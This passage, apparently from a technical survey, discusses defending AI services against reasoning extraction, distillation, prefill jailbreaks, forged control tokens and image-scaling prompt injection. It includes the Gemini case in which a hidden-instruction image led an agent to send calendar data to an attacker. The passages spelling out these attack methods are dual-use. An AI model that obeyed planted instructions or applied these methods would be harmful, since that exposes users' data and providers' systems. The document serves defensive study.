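A valid tag proves that the provider made the block, but not that the block belongs to the conversation in which it arrives. Earlier research had shown that blocks remained usable outside their original context. In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found that they also worked in other customers' accounts and, in many cases, in other models from the same provider. Each provider appeared to be using a single key for all its blocks. One advantage of this was that a customer could switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task without losing the reasoning so far.

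It also let an attacker avoid the best-protected models. Providers train their leading models to refuse to disclose their reasoning, but their smaller and cheaper models are often less protected. When the researchers sent a leading model's block to a less protected model, the service decrypted it as usual, and they could get that model to write out the contents. An attacker could therefore obtain the hidden reasoning without breaking the encryption if any model that could read the block was poorly protected.

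The researchers had no original to compare the extracted reasoning with, so they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported and charged for. On 120 programming problems, the two matched closely in most cases. This is good evidence that the extracted reasoning was nearly complete, though it can't confirm the exact wording.

Customers were also at risk, because developers often publish logs of their work with a model and can't read the encrypted blocks in them. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 published blocks and recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Some of the personal information had never appeared in the user's input. In other tests, the reasoning contained hazardous information even though the model had refused the request in its visible answer, so a filter that read only the answer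 would have missed it. An attacker could also hide instructions in a block, where a person checking the log would not see them.

### Tying a block to its origin

The repair is to make the service check a block's origin. Authenticated encryption has a standard place for such a check, called associated data, which stays outside the ciphertext but enters the calculation of the tag:

tag = MAC(key, ciphertext, A), with A = (account, model, fingerprint of the preceding conversation)

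MAC is the function that computes the tag. The fingerprint is a short value calculated from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and all the earlier messages, and it changes if any of them changes. When a block comes back, the service derives the account and the fingerprint again from the request that carries it, so the tag check fails if the block has been moved to another account or an edited conversation. The service also checks whether the receiving model may read blocks from the model named in A. The provider still stores nothing. This is the textbook construction, and Panfilov and colleagues note that, as of July 2026, no provider had described its own mechanism in detail.

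| What the service checks | What the check prevents | Cost to legitimate users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preceding conversation | Use of a block in a different or altered conversation | Programs that rewrite earlier messages need changes |
| Account | Reading blocks from someone else's published log, or moving collected blocks to a new account after a ban | Work moved between unlinked accounts loses its reasoning |
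| Receiving model | Use of a weaker model to read a stronger one's reasoning | Switching models during a task may lose the reasoning |

Anthropic has introduced all three checks in stages. According to its developer help page, *Preserved thinking*, the service now returns an error if anything before a block has changed. Developers can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead, and the model then answers without seeing them. The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and on the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the highest concentration of abuse among new accounts. Older accounts can still edit the context on those models, which makes them more useful to an attacker.

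The account check covers Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Accounts within the same parent organisation count as linked and can share blocks. If a block comes from an unlinked account, the service drops it and continues without an error.

If someone rewrites an earlier message in a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, the service quietly discards the reasoning that followed it. According to OKdiario, OpenAI's older models, which have weaker protections, can no longer read the new models' reasoning. OpenAI also closed one way for someone who already had another user's block to recover its contents. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Panfilov and colleagues could not repeat their attacks after the providers acknowledged their report. At the end of September 2026, however, OpenAI still had to extend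 its protections to the copies of its models that partner companies host.

Honest developers also have reasons to rewrite a conversation. A long task can exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so many programs replace the oldest messages with a summary (compaction). Other programs insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. All of these edits break the match. Anthropic now offers compaction on its own servers and a way to change tools without altering earlier messages. It warns that dropping the blocks can make the model produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Leaving the context alone lets the service reuse more of its cached work, which makes requests cheaper and faster.

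O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding the reasoning at all. He argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens, and that the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. If customers can't read it, an agent that has stopped following its instructions may run for longer before anyone notices. Summaries partly meet this objection if they include the warning signs. The provider could also monitor the full reasoning for the customer, but it doesn't know the customer's business and may miss a mistake that the customer would spot at once.

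### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

These checks stop a block from moving, but they can't prevent every leak. A model has to read its own reasoning while it writes the answer, so a user can still try to get the model to repeat it. The providers therefore also train their models to refuse such requests and run classifiers, separate programs that label text as permitted or suspicious. OpenAI's classifiers examine both input and output. The output checks cover the data that a model passes to its tools, because reasoning placed in a search query, for example, would otherwise reach the customer. The model should still explain an answer when a user has an ordinary reason to ask.

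Anthropic published its results on 12 October 2026. The company estimated that distillers were extracting 90 to 99 per cent fewer reasoning tokens, according to The Straits Times article *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic attributed this to limits on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that looks for extraction attempts, and action against persistent offenders, including account bans. It claimed a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent for its safety system and compared the system's robustness with that of its safeguards against helping to build biological weapons. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that internal and external testers tried to get past the classifiers, and that Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found.

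The 90 to 99 per cent figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic measured it on its own platform, without an independent audit. A provider can count only the extracted tokens it recognises as such, so the totals before and after the change both omit any method it failed to detect. Some attackers may have moved to another company's models, as KultureGeek points out, which would reduce the count without making Claude any harder to copy. The estimate also covers only reasoning, so it excludes distillers who collect ordinary answers. Several safeguards changed during the same period, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed, so a provider that adopted only the classifier could not expect the same reduction. Anthropic says it does not know how long the defences will withstand new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

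OpenAI instead ran staged attacks, in which it could check each outcome. Its automated testers used six different attacking models and adapted their attempts to the system's responses. They tried to recover reasoning that the target had written either for an earlier request or for the current one. OpenAI reported these average success rates:

| Reasoning the attacker sought | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
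| --- | --- | --- |
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Attacks on earlier reasoning now succeed 270 times less often, and attacks on current reasoning about 25 times less often. Current reasoning used to be the harder target but is now the easier one. That would make sense if much of the improvement for earlier reasoning came from the checks on a block's origin, which don't protect reasoning the model is currently using. OpenAI's figures can't confirm this, because they compare a new model with new safeguards to an old model with old ones. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra with each safeguard switched off in turn would separate the effects.

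Even a success rate of 0.9 per cent matters if an attacker can make many attempts. At the test's average rates, 10,000 attempts would yield about 90 traces for current requests and 20 for earlier ones, compared with 2,290 and 5,400 before. A distiller wants far more responses than that, and Anthropic speaks of millions. Collecting a million traces at 0.9 per cent would take about 111 million attempts, which would give the provider many chances to notice. OpenAI, like Anthropic, tested its own defences, and the rates could rise if attackers find a method its testers did not try.

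### Text that teaches a student less

Some researchers have tried to make the text less useful for training. This is difficult because customers and copiers receive the same text, so any change has to reduce the performance of a student model trained on it without making the text worse for readers.

*Antidistillation Sampling* does this while the teacher chooses its words. At each step a language model has several plausible next tokens, and often two of them serve the reader equally well. The method favours the token that would do more harm to a student. Because the provider doesn't know which student the attacker will train, it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy, as a stand-in. Each candidate token v then gets the score

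log p_teacher(v)/τ + λ·Δ(v)

and the service draws the next token with probability proportional to the exponential of this score. In this score, τ is the temperature and λ controls how strongly the service favours harmful tokens. The harm Δ(v) comes from comparing two versions of the proxy:

Δ(v) = [log p(v; φ + ε∇ℓ) − log p(v; φ)] / ε

Here φ stands for the proxy's weights and ℓ for its loss on a set of test problems. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that makes the proxy worse, so φ + ε∇ℓ is a slightly worse copy of the proxy. If this copy gives a token a higher probability than the original proxy does, training a student on that token pushes the student towards the same worse performance.

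Suppose that at one step the teacher gives "so" a probability of 50 per cent and "then" 45 per cent, with other words making up the rest. If Δ is 0.3 for "then" and 0 for everything else, and both τ and λ are 1, the probabilities become about 43 per cent for "so" and 52 per cent for "then". A reader would hardly notice the change, but over thousands of tokens such changes add up in the student's weights. The provider has to run both versions of the proxy for every token, which adds to the cost of each answer.

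In a test on mathematics problems where the teacher answered 80 per cent correctly, the method reduced the student's accuracy from 62 per cent to about 45 per cent. A larger λ harms the student more but also pulls the teacher further from the words it would normally choose, so the provider must decide how much accuracy to give up. The altered reasoning was mostly sensible but occasionally included irrelevant text, such as fragments of computer code in problems about middle school pupils' pocket money. Such text would confuse a customer who reads the reasoning to check an answer.

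DOGe, short for defensive output generation, builds a similar effect into the model before anyone uses it. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), who developed it, retrain only the teacher's last layer to reduce

(loss on ordinary training text) − λ × (difference from the predictions of proxy students)

The first term keeps the answers useful, and the second makes the teacher's wording hard for a student to imitate. Li and colleagues apply the second term to the intermediate reasoning but not to the final answer. Their objective is close to that of MISLEADER, the defence for picture classifiers, except that the attacker sees words instead of scores. They report that the teacher performed as well as before or better, while students trained on its output did much worse. After retraining, the model needs no extra computing for each answer. But every customer gets the altered wording unless the provider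 also keeps the original last layer and decides which accounts receive which version.

Both methods work mainly on visible reasoning, so they suit a provider that wants to show the full reasoning, perhaps to meet O'Shei's objection, more than one that already hides it. If customers see only a short answer, the provider has fewer words to vary, and any change is more likely to affect something customers need.

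An attacker can also clean the text before training on it. A program can easily filter out the stray fragments of code by discarding any trace that contains very improbable words. In a talk on antidistillation sampling, the presenter conceded that someone who wrote filters could probably get round it. Discarding traces with wrong final answers would remove some of the rest, at least in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A more general method is to have another model paraphrase each trace, which keeps the argument but removes most of the token choices on which the defence depends. This requires an extra model call for each trace, and a weak paraphraser may introduce errors. A defence tested only on students that copy the text word for word has therefore been tested only against the easiest attack to stop.

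Honeypot knowledge would survive paraphrasing better than a marker that depends on wording, because it depends on content. In computer security, a honeypot is bait that legitimate users have no reason to touch. For a language model, the bait could be an invented fact, such as the birthplace of a mathematician who never existed, that the provider places in answers to suspected copiers. If a rival model later repeats the fact, the provider has evidence of where the rival's training data came from. If the provider plants 20 such facts and an independent model has a 1 per cent chance of producing each one by coincidence, the chance that it produces five or more is less than two in a million.

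This kind of bait helps prove copying afterwards but does little to prevent it, since twenty false facts hardly weaken a student model. Planting enough errors to damage the student would be poisoning rather than a honeypot. Attackers could then compare answers from several providers and discard any claim that appears in only one, or use only prompts whose answers they can verify, such as programming tasks with tests. An answer about an invented mathematician also reaches only people who ask about him, so the provider has to put false statements into answers about real subjects to reach a copier who chooses the questions.

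### Customers under wrongful suspicion

A provider that alters answers only for suspected copiers will sometimes alter them for legitimate customers. Even with a low false positive rate, many of the requests it flags can be legitimate. Suppose that a service receives a million legitimate requests and 1,000 extraction attempts, and that its classifier catches 99 per cent of the attempts while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the legitimate requests. It flags 990 attempts and 1,000 legitimate requests, so about half of the flagged requests are legitimate. The errors would also fall more heavily on customers whose requests resemble a copier's, such as a researcher who studies how models reason or a teacher who asks for every step of a proof.

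If the service blocks a legitimate request, the customer knows that something went wrong and can rephrase, complain or go elsewhere, even if the provider charges for the request. A customer who receives a subtly worse answer has no such warning and is unlikely to complain, because the answer looks normal. They may put the invented fact in a report or act on the weakened reasoning. With Caliber's noisy scores, the provider can set how much accuracy a suspected account keeps, but nobody can set a comparable limit on the harm from a false statement, because it depends on what the reader does with the statement.

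Anthropic has faced a version of this objection. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the company's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which describes measures that make the model less effective on requests about developing advanced language models. These measures respond to the subject of a request and don't insert false information into the answers. The complaint in Willison's title is that users aren't notified, and it would be stronger against a provider that deliberately gave wrong information.

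The argument for altering answers secretly is that a visible refusal shows attackers which requests the provider has recognised, so they can change their method or open a new account. A copier who receives altered answers may instead waste weeks of training before noticing. Secrecy helps most when the evidence against an account is weak, because with strong evidence the provider can close the account and lose little. But when the evidence is weak, more of the people who receive altered answers are ordinary customers. A provider could reduce the harm by altering only the phrasing of the reasoning, leaving every fact and final answer intact, and by stating in its terms that it does so. Antidistillation sampling with a small λ comes close to altering only the phrasing, although it can still lower the teacher's accuracy.

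## Restricting and standardising the inputs a service accepts

A provider can also make probing harder by restricting what customers send. A request to a language model service may contain a system prompt, a list of tools, earlier messages, attached files and settings such as the temperature. The customer's program writes all of these, so an attacker can vary any of them, alone or in combination. Five optional settings with three values each allow 243 combinations, and a provider that varies one setting at a time tests only 11 of them. Untested combinations can be dangerous, as with the combination of log-probabilities and logit bias at OpenAI. Removing one setting reduces the number of combinations to 81.

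### Types, ranges and sizes

The picture filter could accept only JPEG and PNG files up to a fixed size and reject everything else before any other code reads it. Each additional format needs its own decoder, which may contain bugs. Rejecting a malformed file is also safer than repairing it, because two parts of the service may repair it differently, so that the filter checks one picture while users see another. BigML's input rules were too loose because they allowed blank features, which helped attackers reconstruct its decision trees.

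Checking the type and range of each input blocks forbidden values, no matter how many queries an attacker sends. However, the attacker can still use any permitted value, and most adversarial examples are valid images.

Anthropic has withdrawn several settings from its recent models. An unofficial guide, *Claude Opus 4.7*, lists temperature among them, along with two settings that restrict the model to its most likely tokens. Carlini and colleagues had warned that an unrestricted temperature might leak logits, so the removal closes a possible leak, whatever Anthropic's reason. Developers can no longer use these settings to make answers more or less varied. Anthropic also rejects requests that force Claude Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 to call a tool. Developers who forced calls to get correctly formatted tool inputs can use its "strict tool use" option instead.

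### Characters and tokens that people do not see

Two pieces of text can look identical on screen but contain different characters. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks like the Latin "a", and a zero-width space is invisible. A filter that searches for a forbidden word will miss it if one letter comes from another alphabet. The survey *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022) describes research in which Boucher and colleagues studied commercial text systems from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and IBM and concluded that such systems need thorough input cleaning.

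Cleaning text means converting it to one standard form, deleting invisible characters and replacing look-alike characters. This can damage legitimate text. Persian spelling uses an invisible character inside words, some emoji use one to join several symbols, and replacing every Cyrillic "а" would ruin Russian. A provider can limit the harm by replacing look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets. Deleting an invisible character stops anyone from using it, but replacing look-alikes only makes attacks harder, because there are many other ways to misspell a word. The filter and the model also have to receive the same cleaned text, or an attacker can exploit the difference.

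A chat model receives the whole conversation as one sequence, in which reserved control tokens mark where each turn begins and who wrote it. If the service converts a customer's typed imitation of a marker into the real token, the customer can forge an instruction from the developer. The provider can prevent this by letting only its own code insert reserved tokens and encoding the same characters from a customer as ordinary text. This permanently prevents customers from forging markers, adds almost no overhead, and still lets programmers ask the model about them. An attacker can still claim in plain words to be the developer, and whether the model acts on that claim depends on its training.

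### Who may write the model's side

Some services let customers write the beginning of the model's reply, a feature called prefill. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for formatting, since a reply that starts with an opening brace will continue as structured data without any introduction. A prefilled name could also help the model stay in character during role play. Attackers can use prefill to get past a model's usual refusal, because a model tends to continue a reply that already begins by agreeing.

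Newer Claude models no longer allow prefill. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, Databricks customer cormierjohn quotes the error Claude Opus 4.7 returned, which states that the conversation must end with a user message. Developers can request structured data through a separate option, but those who used prefill for role play have to rely on instructions, which the model may follow less closely.

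This rule protects only the latest reply. The customer's program resends the earlier turns, and it can include among them an invented reply in which the model agreed to help. Anthropic's check on edited conversations covers part of this gap, but the error that its *Release notes* describe depends on a returned block of reasoning, so a program that leaves out these blocks can presumably still send an invented history. To prevent this completely, a provider would have to store each conversation itself and accept only the next user message. Customers could then no longer correct, shorten or branch a conversation unless the provider built those functions too.

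### How shrinking can change a picture

Input processing can create openings of its own. Many image models need pictures of a fixed size, so the service shrinks larger ones first. The fastest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps one pixel from each block and ignores the rest. Suppose that a service shrinks this picture of 6 by 6 pixels to 2 by 2. The numbers give brightness, from 0 for black to 255 for white:

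```
200  200  200  200  200  200
200    0  200  200  200  200
200  200  200  200  200  200
200  200  200  200  200  200
200  200  200  200    0  200
200  200  200  200  200  200
```

If the service keeps the centre of each 3 by 3 block, the model receives the picture on the left. If it averages each block, the model receives the one on the right:

```
  0  200          178  200
200    0          200  178
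```

The user sees a light grey image with two specks, but after nearest-neighbour scaling the model receives a black diagonal. This method keeps about one pixel in 21 when it reduces a real photograph from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side. An attacker who sets those pixels determines the model's entire input, and needs to know only the scaling method and the final size to find them.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the attack to this uneven use of pixels. Other common methods calculate each new pixel from a small window of old ones. If the window is σ pixels wide and the picture shrinks by a factor of β in each direction, the share of pixels that count is at most

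(σ/β)²

When a picture is shrunk by a factor β of 8 using a window 2 pixels wide, at most one pixel in 16 affects the result. An attacker can increase β by uploading a larger picture. The researchers tested the image libraries OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow, and asked 36 people to identify what they saw in manipulated pictures. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, people missed most of the hidden images once β exceeded 5. Most of Pillow's scaling methods widen the window as β grows, and people always noticed the hidden image with the two such methods tested.

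Area averaging fixes the weakness because every pixel counts equally. To turn one of the four final pixels black, the attacker would have to blacken all nine pixels in its block, which the user would see. Averaging takes more computation and can blur details that the model needs. It also leaves traces like the two values of 178. In the tests, these were too faint to produce the attacker's chosen label but sometimes led to a wrong one. Quiring and colleagues therefore also proposed replacing each pixel that the scaling method reads with the median of its neighbours, which removes the traces but takes even longer.

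A provider that can't change its scaling method can look for the manipulation instead. The altered pixels lie at regular intervals, which produce peaks at predictable places in the image's frequency spectrum. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) used these peaks to catch every attack that replaced the whole image, but attackers who knew about the check could evade it. A second check, which compared pixels within the image, withstood such attackers. It was less reliable against attacks that altered only a small area, missing up to a quarter of them.

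### The attacks on production systems

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes successful image-scaling attacks on Google's Gemini command-line tool, web interface and programming interface, as well as Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark. The researchers identified each system's scaling method with test pictures such as checkerboards and concentric circles. They then made pictures with dark areas that turned red when the service shrank them, so that black text containing instructions for the model stood out. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) was too optimistic when it called these attacks easy to detect and defeat, and considered knowing about them more than half the battle.

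Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. Customers then have to shrink large images themselves, but they can check the result before sending it. Where a service has to transform an image, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the version the model receives. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original instead. Trail of Bits also advises against relying on whichever scaling method seems least vulnerable. This is sensible for methods that weight pixels unequally, but area averaging removes the cause of the attack, so a service that has to shrink images should still use it.

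A preview helps someone who uploads a stranger's picture without knowing what it contains. It doesn't help when the uploader is the attacker, as with the picture filter, where the attacker wants the filter to check a harmless image while the public sees the banned one. A website can deal with this by publishing the same reduced version that the filter checked.

Conversions other than image scaling may need the same scrutiny. The abstract of a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, mentions audio transformations and dithering, which uses patterns of dots to imitate missing colours.

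### Keeping documents from acting as instructions

In the attack on the Gemini command-line tool, a user uploaded an ordinary-looking picture that contained hidden instructions for the model to send data from the user's calendar to the attacker. The tool was connected to Zapier, a service that links applications, and its default configuration for Zapier allowed every action without the user's confirmation. Better scaling would have stopped this picture, but an attacker could put the same instructions in a web page or an email.

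A provider can put documents in their own input field, mark where they begin and end, and train the model to treat them as material to read rather than instructions to follow. A separate classifier can also check documents for instructions. These measures make attacks harder but do not rule them out, because the model still processes the document and the user's request together, and a carefully written document may influence what it does.

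Ordinary code outside the model can enforce a firmer limit. Trail of Bits argues that text in an input, especially text inside an image, should never trigger a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it. The confirmation has to show what will happen, such as which calendar entries will go to which address. Frequent confirmation requests slow down an agent and lead people to approve without reading. The model must also be unable to change the confirmation settings, since earlier attacks on coding tools bypassed confirmation by changing the tools' configuration. The strictest option is to prevent the model from sending anything outside while it is reading untrusted material. This permanently blocks the route, but it also prevents an assistant from reading an email and answering it in one task.

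### Transformations meant to remove manipulation

Many researchers hoped that routine changes to a picture would remove an attacker's small alterations. Compression discards fine detail, random cropping shifts the pixels, and reducing colour depth rounds each value to one of a few levels. With 16 levels instead of 256, brightness values of 100 and 103 both become 102, so a change of three disappears.

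These defences did well in early tests because they interfered with the attacker's calculations. An attacker with the weights follows the gradient, but rounding is flat between its steps. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to get round this. If the transformation g leaves a picture looking much the same, the attacker can apply g as usual and then calculate the gradient as if g had done nothing:

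∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. An attacker facing random transformations averages the gradient over many draws and finds a change to the input that works for nearly all of them.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on disrupting the gradient, and they defeated six of these completely and one partly. One defence transformed images using methods that included cropping, compression and reduced colour depth. Its strongest version had kept accuracy above 60 per cent in earlier tests, but the new attack reduced this to zero. Another defence resized each image at random and added a random border. Its designers had said that an attack accounting for all the possible variations was computationally impossible, and their own best attack left accuracy at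 32.8 per cent. An attack that averaged over random variations reduced it to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten.

They also listed warning signs of a disrupted gradient, such as when random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Other researchers began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence can pass the checklist and still fail against a better attack.

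### What the attacker gains by knowing the preprocessing

These attackers had the weights. Preprocessing is a greater obstacle to outsiders, who have to search with queries. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) measured this effect with attacks that use only labels. The figures below are for HopSkipJump, a more efficient successor to the Boundary Attack. They give the average size of the change needed to produce any wrong label, so larger numbers are better for the defender.

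| Preprocessing | Attacker who ignores it | Attacker who knows it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour shrinking from 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| 16 levels per colour | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

An attacker who ignores the preprocessing wastes queries on differences that never reach the model. More queries don't solve this. With a related attack, the changes stopped getting smaller after about 10,000 queries, and the uninformed attacker never caught up with the informed one. An attacker who knows that the service shrinks pictures can shrink the picture first, search at the small size, and then calculate the large picture closest to the original that shrinks to the result. If the service reduces colour depth, the attacker can concentrate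 on pixel values near a rounding threshold. For example, raising a pixel from 110 to 111 changes the value the model receives from 102 to 119.

Attackers who knew about the compression could fool the model even more easily than with no preprocessing, perhaps because compressed pictures were less like its training data. Only the neural network compression kept much of its effect, and a provider would have to run that network on every picture.

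Keeping the preprocessing secret gives little protection. In an attack by Sitawarin and colleagues, the attacker first finds two pictures that differ by the smallest possible step in a single pixel but receive different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Almost any disturbance to these pictures will give both the same label. The attacker then guesses a preprocessing method and alters both pictures in ways that this method would erase. If the labels stay different through repeated trials, the guess is probably right. On models hosted on Hugging Face, identifying a common resizing method took about 49 queries on average, a compression setting took 70, and an arbitrary resizing method took 632. The attacker can use the answer for every later picture until the provider changes the method.

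Protecting the scaling step does not protect the model behind it. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) attacked the two together. They tested five scaling defences, two filters and three detectors, and got past four. The defences blocked hidden pictures, but an attacker could still use the scaling step to conceal ordinary adversarial changes.

### What randomness still adds

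Randomising inputs works better against attackers who search by sending queries than against those who have the model's weights. Sitawarin and colleagues cite two studies in which adding a little random noise to each input impeded all the label-only attacks then known. These attacks search near the model's decision boundary, where noise makes the label unreliable. For example, if a picture just on the allowed side passes 52 per cent of the time and one just on the banned side passes 48 per cent of the time, the attacker has to send a picture roughly 2,500 times to tell which side it is on with about 98 per cent reliability. The repeated queries also make the search easier to notice, so some defences combine random cropping with a record of earlier queries.

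An attacker who knows how a randomised filter works may be able to calculate its average effect without extra queries, as Gao and colleagues did on their own computers. Adding fresh noise to each submission can also let an attacker succeed by resubmitting the same input. If a banned picture has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 submissions will pass. Deriving the noise from the input, as with Caliber, prevents this only when the attacker resubmits exactly the same picture. Too much noise makes the model worse for everyone unless it was trained to handle noise, as in randomised smoothing.

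For text, the nearest equivalent is paraphrasing, in which a second model rewrites each prompt before the main model reads it. This breaks up strings of characters that an attacker has optimised symbol by symbol. A jailbreak that relies on an argument or story may survive, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, and an attacker can test wordings until one survives paraphrasing. The provider also pays for an extra model call on every request, and some customers need the model to read their exact words. For example, if a customer asks the model to point out the spelling mistakes in a letter, the paraphraser would correct them before the model saw them.

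## Account checks, usage limits and the detection of copying campaigns

Input rules apply equally to every customer, but a provider can also ask customers who they are, count their requests, and close accounts that seem to be probing the model. These measures matter most against copying, because a company that distils a model sends valid requests and receives ordinary answers. Often only the number and pattern of its requests distinguish it from other customers.

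### Limits on each account

A rate limit caps how fast an account can send requests. In a common design, each account holds up to b credits, spends one credit per request and regains r credits per second. In any period of t seconds, it can therefore send at most

b + r·t

requests. With b = 60 and r = 1, a customer can send 60 requests at once but no more than 3,660 in an hour. The stored credits allow for short bursts of work, and the refill rate determines how much someone can collect over weeks. Language model services usually limit tokens too, because one request may contain a whole book.

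An attacker can get around a per-account usage limit by using many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, sent from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a developer testing a product could easily reach. Attempts to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models peaked over two days in July. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, an average of fewer than four each. A per-account limit low enough to stop them would have been too strict for ordinary customers.

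Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from September, gives figures for several later campaigns. The last column divides them out.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
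| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot AI | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| July spike at OpenAI | 2 days | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 2 |

A limit of 500 requests a day would have affected the average account in only one of these campaigns, Alibaba's. Its operators could still have made requests at the same rate by using about 6,000 accounts instead of 3,500.

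Limits do more when the provider also closes accounts. If an account costs c to open and lasts for q queries, and the service charges p per query, the attacker pays

p + c/q

for each query. Suppose that an account costs $5. Spread over 670 queries, this adds less than a cent to each, but if the provider closes the account after four queries, it adds $1.25. A rate limit alone changes neither c nor q, because an attacker can leave thousands of slow accounts running for months. By October 2026, Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts that it linked to distillation, according to The Straits Times. Whether bans hurt depends on how cheaply the attacker can replace the accounts.

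### Identity checks, regional limits and tiers

Identity checks make accounts harder to replace. A service can ask for a phone number, a payment card or an official document, which are all harder to fake than an email address. Anthropic may demand verification when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Checking only suspicious accounts means that most customers don't have to hand over documents, but it misses attackers whose accounts look normal. In February the company also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most.

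An identity check fails when someone other than the verified customer uses the account. Proxy services known as transfer stations resell access to American models, and according to Anthropic they often use keys stolen from legitimate companies. Customers can reduce this risk by restricting each key to their own network addresses and setting a spending cap. The cap also limits the bill if a thief gets past the address restriction.

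Proxies defeat regional limits in a similar way. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A service can look up the country of a request's network address, but a request sent through a proxy shows the proxy's address. Most of the accounts that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Evidence for this market also comes from May 2026 research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who documented transfer stations operating openly on Taobao, GitHub and Telegram, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*.

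Regional limits may even help copiers hide. Ordinary developers in an excluded country have no authorised way to buy access, so some of them use the same proxies as the copiers, whose requests then become harder to pick out. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A provider that closes such a network also cuts off people who were using the model only for coding help.

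With tiered access, a provider offers its ordinary functions to everyone and reserves the riskier ones for customers it has vetted. Anthropic keeps Mythos 5 from the general public and, as of September, had seen no attempts to distil it. Vetting may explain this, but attackers may also have had easier targets. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, whose safeguards degraded the attack. They then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. A provider that restricts one model therefore has to consider what an attacker can get from the next best one.

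Tiers also help when the content of a request isn't enough to decide whether to answer it. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme may ask the same question about how a virus spreads. Anthropic concludes from its cases of biological misuse that providers will need information about accounts and institutions to identify legitimate users, as well as filters for the most dangerous material.

### Raising the price of probing

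Instead of capping queries, a provider can require computing work for each one. In calibrated proof of work, which Dziedzic and colleagues proposed in 2022, the service sends a random string to the customer's computer. The computer has to find a number that can be combined with the string and put through a standard hash function to give a result beginning with k zero bits. This takes about 2ᵏ attempts on average, but the service can check the answer with one calculation. At a million attempts per second, a puzzle with k = 20 takes about a second on average, and one with k = 27 takes over two minutes.

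Calibration means setting k according to how much a customer's queries have revealed about the model. Dziedzic and colleagues estimated this with methods from differential privacy, a field that measures how much an answer discloses about the data behind it. They reported that the puzzles could raise a copier's computing effort up to a hundredfold while at most doubling an ordinary user's.

Puzzles that get harder as requests add up work less well against an attacker with many accounts. If the service counts requests separately for each account, someone who sends four requests from each of 4,000 accounts never reaches the hard puzzles. The puzzles also burden a student with an old phone more than a company that trains language models, which has plenty of processors.

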